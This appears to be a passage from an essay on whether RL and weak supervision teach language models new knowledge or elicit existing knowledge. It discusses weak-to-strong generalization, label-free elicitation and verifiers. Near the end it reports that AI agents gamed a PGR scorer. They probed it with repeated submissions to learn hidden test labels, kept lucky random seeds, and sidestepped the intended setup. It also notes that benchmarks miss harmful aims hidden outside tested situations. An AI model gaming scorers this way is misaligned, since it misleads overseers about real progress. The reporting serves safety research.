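A small number of bits can still be enough for a discovery. The program in the earlier example needs ten improvements, each with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a proposal. Finding all ten means picking out one possibility in 10^30, which takes about 100 bits. Each scored proposal provides 0.011 bits on average, so the 10,000 proposals needed to find the improvements one by one provide about 114 bits, slightly more than required.

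Counting the bits in rewards also misses what a system can work out for itself. The results of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games would fit in about 0.6 megabytes, roughly the text of a novel, but that figure doesn't include what the system worked out by applying the rules to find good moves. Counting only the verdicts on AlphaProof's finished proofs would similarly leave out Lean's response to each step it tried.

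So the low information content of rewards doesn't show that RL can add little knowledge of mathematics or games, where the answers follow from rules. The argument is much stronger for arbitrary facts. A model can learn the year a novel came out by reading one sentence. If it has to guess among 100 equally likely years and the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", it needs about 50 guesses on average.

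### How small an update can be

If rewards carry little information, a small change to the weights should be enough to store what RL teaches. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. One of its experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and training it with RL worked as well as training the full model.

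Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, using RL to change only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Supervised training with an update of the same size reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store a solution's irrelevant details along with the useful ones, while rewards help RL separate the two.

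It is unclear how much the 13 parameters added, because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. On six math benchmarks, changing 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from training the whole model. For a version of Qwen already specialized in mathematics, changing 196 parameters achieved only 29%.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold much new mathematics, so this result is good evidence for the elicitation reading on GSM8K. It is weaker evidence about harder skills, since the model could already solve most GSM8K problems. A better test would be whether tiny updates can teach a skill the model lacked, such as the shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' invented grammar.

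When nothing limits the size of its changes, RL can alter hundreds of millions of parameters. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL changed 5% to 30% of the parameters in ten models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is 350 million. The changes were also nearly full-rank, so a small LoRA could not reproduce them exactly, even if it could match the model's performance.

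### New facts and shrinking variety

Fine-tuning can add a fact to a model without making the fact easy to use. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "[person] composed [piece of music]." The models could complete the statements in the original order but could not name the composer when given the piece. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues found that models often drew more flexible conclusions from information in their prompt than from the same information learned by fine-tuning. Adding such conclusions to the training data improved the results of fine-tuning.

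Teaching a model new facts can also make it more likely to state falsehoods. Gekhman and colleagues found this effect in 2024, and found that models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew. A model fine-tuned on a new theorem might also recite it on request but fail to notice when another problem requires it. Pretraining data usually contains many different discussions of an important result, which probably makes the result easier for the model to use.

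Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make that output less varied. If a model uses an unusual method in one of every 1,000 solutions, a random sample of 1,000 solutions has a 37% chance of missing the method entirely. A model trained on that sample may then use the method even less. A verifier that removes wrong solutions from the sample cannot add correct ones that the model never wrote.

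Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained on the output of the previous one, the models lose rare content first and eventually produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding model output to the original human data, rather than replacing it, avoids this collapse. The systems described above take similar precautions. AlphaProof kept human proofs in every training batch, and STaR restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting.

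### When discoveries become pretraining text

Developers can also pass discoveries on to a new model through its pretraining text. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 are public, so future models will probably be trained on them, along with other people's explanations and corrections. If a model trained in 2027 can describe the code in the Unique Games proof, it may have learned about it from pretraining, even though an earlier model found it through search or long reasoning.

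This makes experiments on the source of a model's abilities harder to interpret. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main comparison because Qwen's pretraining data had improved its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the model learns during RL. Such data can include solutions written by earlier models trained with RL. An experiment might then correctly find that RL only sharpened what a base model could already do, even though RL on an earlier model had created the ability.

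A published proof gives the next model the result and a way to reach it, but usually leaves out the first model's failed approaches and the reasons for abandoning them. An AI company can train on its own complete records of that work, which competitors who have only the paper can't do.

To find out where a later model's knowledge came from, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with the AI-written proofs and the discussion of them in its training text and one without. The developer would need reliable records of when each document appeared and whether an AI system wrote it, because a model's weights do not record where it learned a technique.

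## What weak supervision can draw out of each kind of knowledge

When a supervisor has no verifier for a model's answers, imperfect labels may be the only way to draw out what the model knows. Researchers have tested how much such labels can draw out by using a small model in place of the supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable system.

### GPT-4 with a much weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task and had this weak teacher label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as a ceiling. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten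 million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the teacher scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, one point changes the PGR by 50 percentage points. The measure also requires correct labels for the ceiling and the test, so nobody can calculate it for a task whose answers people cannot check.

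| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | PGR with the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 10% | About 30% to 40% |

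The improvement on the language benchmarks came from a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. EleutherAI tried several methods, and only this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement. In chess, passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped. But some students trained by much weaker teachers played worse than the same model without this training, so weak labels can also hide an ability.

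Reward modeling means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Of the three tasks, it is the closest to how companies train their assistants. The 30% to 40% in the table is slightly inflated, because Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by using the correct labels.

### Why a student can beat its labels

Labels may only have to pick out a concept that the student already has. Suppose the student's internal activity represents 1,000 yes-or-no properties of an answer, and one of them is correctness. The teacher's labels are right 70% of the time, and the other 999 properties match them only by chance. Out of 200 labels, correctness will match about 140, while the best of the others will typically match about 123. The 200 labels will therefore identify the right property about 99% of the time, though they would be far too few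 to teach a difficult skill from nothing.

The method fails if one of the 1,000 properties is "what the teacher would say". That property matches every label, including the wrong ones, so each additional label is more evidence for it.

Burns and colleagues tested both situations with simple classifiers. The student did little better than the teacher when it could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, but much better when the mistakes were equally frequent but random. In their main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. This trend may not continue, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes.

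One response is to rely less on the weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the strong model to predict which questions it can already answer and uses weak labels only for the rest, which worked better than always using them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak teachers and learns to give more weight to the more reliable ones, because the teachers' quality varies more on unfamiliar data. People supervising a superhuman system would often be working with such data.

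### Knowledge the student met in pretraining

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because of "pretraining leakage". GPT-4's training text very likely included science questions like those in one of the benchmarks, and the chess games in it came from players rated 1800 or higher, so the student models had already seen people do these tasks well. Models might acquire superhuman knowledge without such examples, for instance through RL, and Burns and colleagues suspect that this knowledge would be harder to elicit.

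"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a small test in which the students had never seen people do the task. The students were vision models that had learned from images without labels, and the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, closing 58% of the gap between teacher and ceiling (its PGR). A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. So weak labels can work even if the model has never seen people do the task. But people chose ImageNet's categories, partly because they look different from one another, so the test is weak evidence about concepts that people lack.

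*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how students' ability to outperform weaker teachers changes during pretraining. The students were 154 saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, and the teachers had about 1 billion parameters. The task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest versions generally failed to beat their teachers, while later ones succeeded until the gains leveled off.

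Each version's performance closely tracked how easily a linear classifier could read the concept from its internal activity. This is not very surprising, because each student was a linear classifier attached to a frozen network and could use only what such a classifier can read. The experiment still shows that the same labels can be useless to one network and useful to a later version of it.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) prove in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* that weak feedback can succeed by eliciting latent knowledge from a pretrained model. But Yao and colleagues note that in some theoretical settings a student can outperform its teacher without any pretraining.

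### Eliciting knowledge without any labels

If labels only point to a concept the model already has, it may be possible to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label examples itself and then fine-tune it on the results. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

U = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled examples) − I

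Here P is the probability the model gives to label y_i for example x_i, and I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being labeled correct. α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs contradictions. It usually keeps a change only if the change raises U.

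On checking solutions to grade-school math problems, this method reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. It also outperformed people at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The model was right 80% of the time and five annotators only 60%, although the task relied on gender, a category that everyone understands.

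Wen and colleagues also designed a task that should be impossible for the method, in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. It did no better than chance. The model could surely recognize the word "sun", but nothing in the task connected the word with quality, so a preference for sun poems was no more coherent to the model than any other preference.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in less artificial cases. When they asked models to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code, or when some of the questions had no factual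 answer. No method was reliable, including those trained on correct labels for easier questions, and combining methods helped only partly.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why label-free methods work. The pretrained model acts as a prior, an initial estimate of which sets of answers are plausible, and the methods look for a set to which the model assigns high probability. If so, the answers they find depend on what the model learned in pretraining. The methods could keep an error that appears throughout human writing, because that error could be perfectly coherent with the model's other answers.

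### Wrong answers as rewards

RL can also use weak supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to some of their training problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in math and science when 70% of the problems had wrong answers. Llama models did noticeably worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text.

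The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on examples of worked reasoning. It too could then learn math when 70% of the rewards were wrong. They conclude that success is "largely determined before RL begins".

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen improved even when they rewarded only incorrect answers, which may partly explain Qwen's tolerance for wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that a model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts, so their experiment tests whether weak rewards can strengthen an ability that a model sometimes shows, not whether they can build one that is missing.

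### What there is to elicit in each case

What weak labels can draw out of a model depends on where the knowledge is when supervision begins, and knowledge with very different origins can be in the same place by then. So weak labels may also draw out competence that didn't come from pretraining, although these results seem to support the argument that they can't.

Knowledge from pretraining is already in the weights, and it is often tied to human concepts because people wrote the text. The remaining difficulty is how prominent that knowledge is, as in the experiments with poems and political statements. This is harder to overcome when the model knows something that experts get wrong, because the model may represent both what is true and what experts believe. The experts' labels fit both equally well when the experts are right, but favor expert opinion when they are wrong.

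A skill learned through RL is also in the weights by the time anyone labels examples, so its origin does not put it out of reach. Whether weak supervision can draw it out depends mostly on whether it matches a human concept. AlphaZero's network developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. A person could probably label some positions by how safe the king is and train a simple classifier to read the network's assessment of king safety. This method would fail for a concept people lack, because nobody could label the positions even roughly. The supervisor would have to learn the concept first, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's examples.

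On tasks like those it practiced, a model usually shows such a skill without any labels. Labels become useful when a supervisor wants the model to apply the skill to a different task, such as when a model trained to find proofs is asked to point out doubtful steps in its own proofs. This may be feasible, since Wen and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity strongly indicated whether their reasoning was correct.

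Weak supervision cannot draw out an answer that has to be found by search, because the answer is not in a model's weights or anywhere else until something computes it. Before AlphaEvolve ran, no labels could have drawn out its arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, and labels detailed enough to specify the arrangement would already have contained the answer. Labels could still have improved a model's ability to search, for example by training it to recognize promising partial results.

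Models can reach some answers with only a little computation. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that training models with RL to reason before they answer improved their use of knowledge already in their weights. Once a long search or chain of reasoning ends, people can examine the result, although it may be as hard to read as some of the 2026 proofs. If developers then train a model on that result, it becomes knowledge in the weights that labels might elicit.

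An experimental result is recorded in the measurements, so an auditor can examine it without eliciting anything from a model, whether or not the result is also in the weights. Ginkgo's lab could make GPT-5's cheapest protein mixture again and measure the yield even if GPT-5 no longer existed. The model mainly contributes by choosing experiments and interpreting results. The supervisor needs complete records and an understanding of what the instruments measured. Those records may still not settle how to interpret the result. For example, the DNA repeats that Claude found are in public databases, but nobody knows what they are for.

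### Replacing labels with a verifier

Where a verifier exists, weak labels may be unnecessary. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) combines guidance from a weak teacher with rewards from a verifier. In its analysis, the verifier's objective and the student itself limit how far the student can improve, but the teacher's ability does not.

A weak model can pass a verifier's rewards on to a stronger one. Under the idealized formula for RL with a KL penalty, the change in an answer's probability determines its reward, up to a scale and a constant. Comparing copies of a small model saved before and after RL therefore gives an estimate of the reward. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained larger models to favor whatever RL had made more likely in the small one, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*.

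RL had raised the small model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%. Qwen3-4B, a stronger student, started at 72.5% and still improved to 77.6%. On the 2025 exam it went from 65.6% to 68.8%. Another student rose from 56.7% to 63.1% on the 2024 exam, but fell to about 50% when it imitated the small model directly. The verifier never had to score the stronger models' training answers, so this is a practical way to reuse supervision. However, the gains are in average accuracy and may not include any problems that the students could not solve at all before.

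In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues turned research on weak supervision into a task with a verifier. They asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find better ways for a model with 4 billion parameters to learn from one with half a billion, and scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two human researchers had reached 23% on a chat preference task after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Because they could make unlimited submissions, some of that gain may come from fitting the test, but their best method also worked on separate math and programming tasks.

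On the programming task, agents wrote tests for the candidate programs, ran them, and used the results as labels, bypassing both the weak teacher and the strong student. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would be an excellent method for someone who only wanted to know which programs worked.

### What a verifier does not certify

A verifier checks a result without regard to what the system was trying to do. In the same project, agents sometimes learned the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure about by submitting their predictions twice, with one label changed, and comparing the scores. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best by luck. The scoring program worked as designed, and none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken these gains for progress, but the agents'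 logs also record their failed attempts and the steps they took.

Developers can score some kinds of conduct too. Anthropic reports that Claude found ways to reduce ten alignment failures, each measured by a benchmark. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence about behavior in situations like the tests, but a harmful aim that affected behavior only in other situations would not lower the score.

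A verifier also cannot determine whether a question was worth answering. A computer can check a proof of an uninteresting theorem as easily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing between questions depends on what people value, so it is more like reward modeling, the task where Burns and colleagues got the worst results from plain weak labels.

The newer methods may do better, but the evidence from realistic training is mixed. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used their label-free method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods on Anthropic's production system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but on the production system it gained only half a point, which could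 be noise. They suspect they elicited the model's judgment poorly, because they asked it to choose between two replies without reasoning first.
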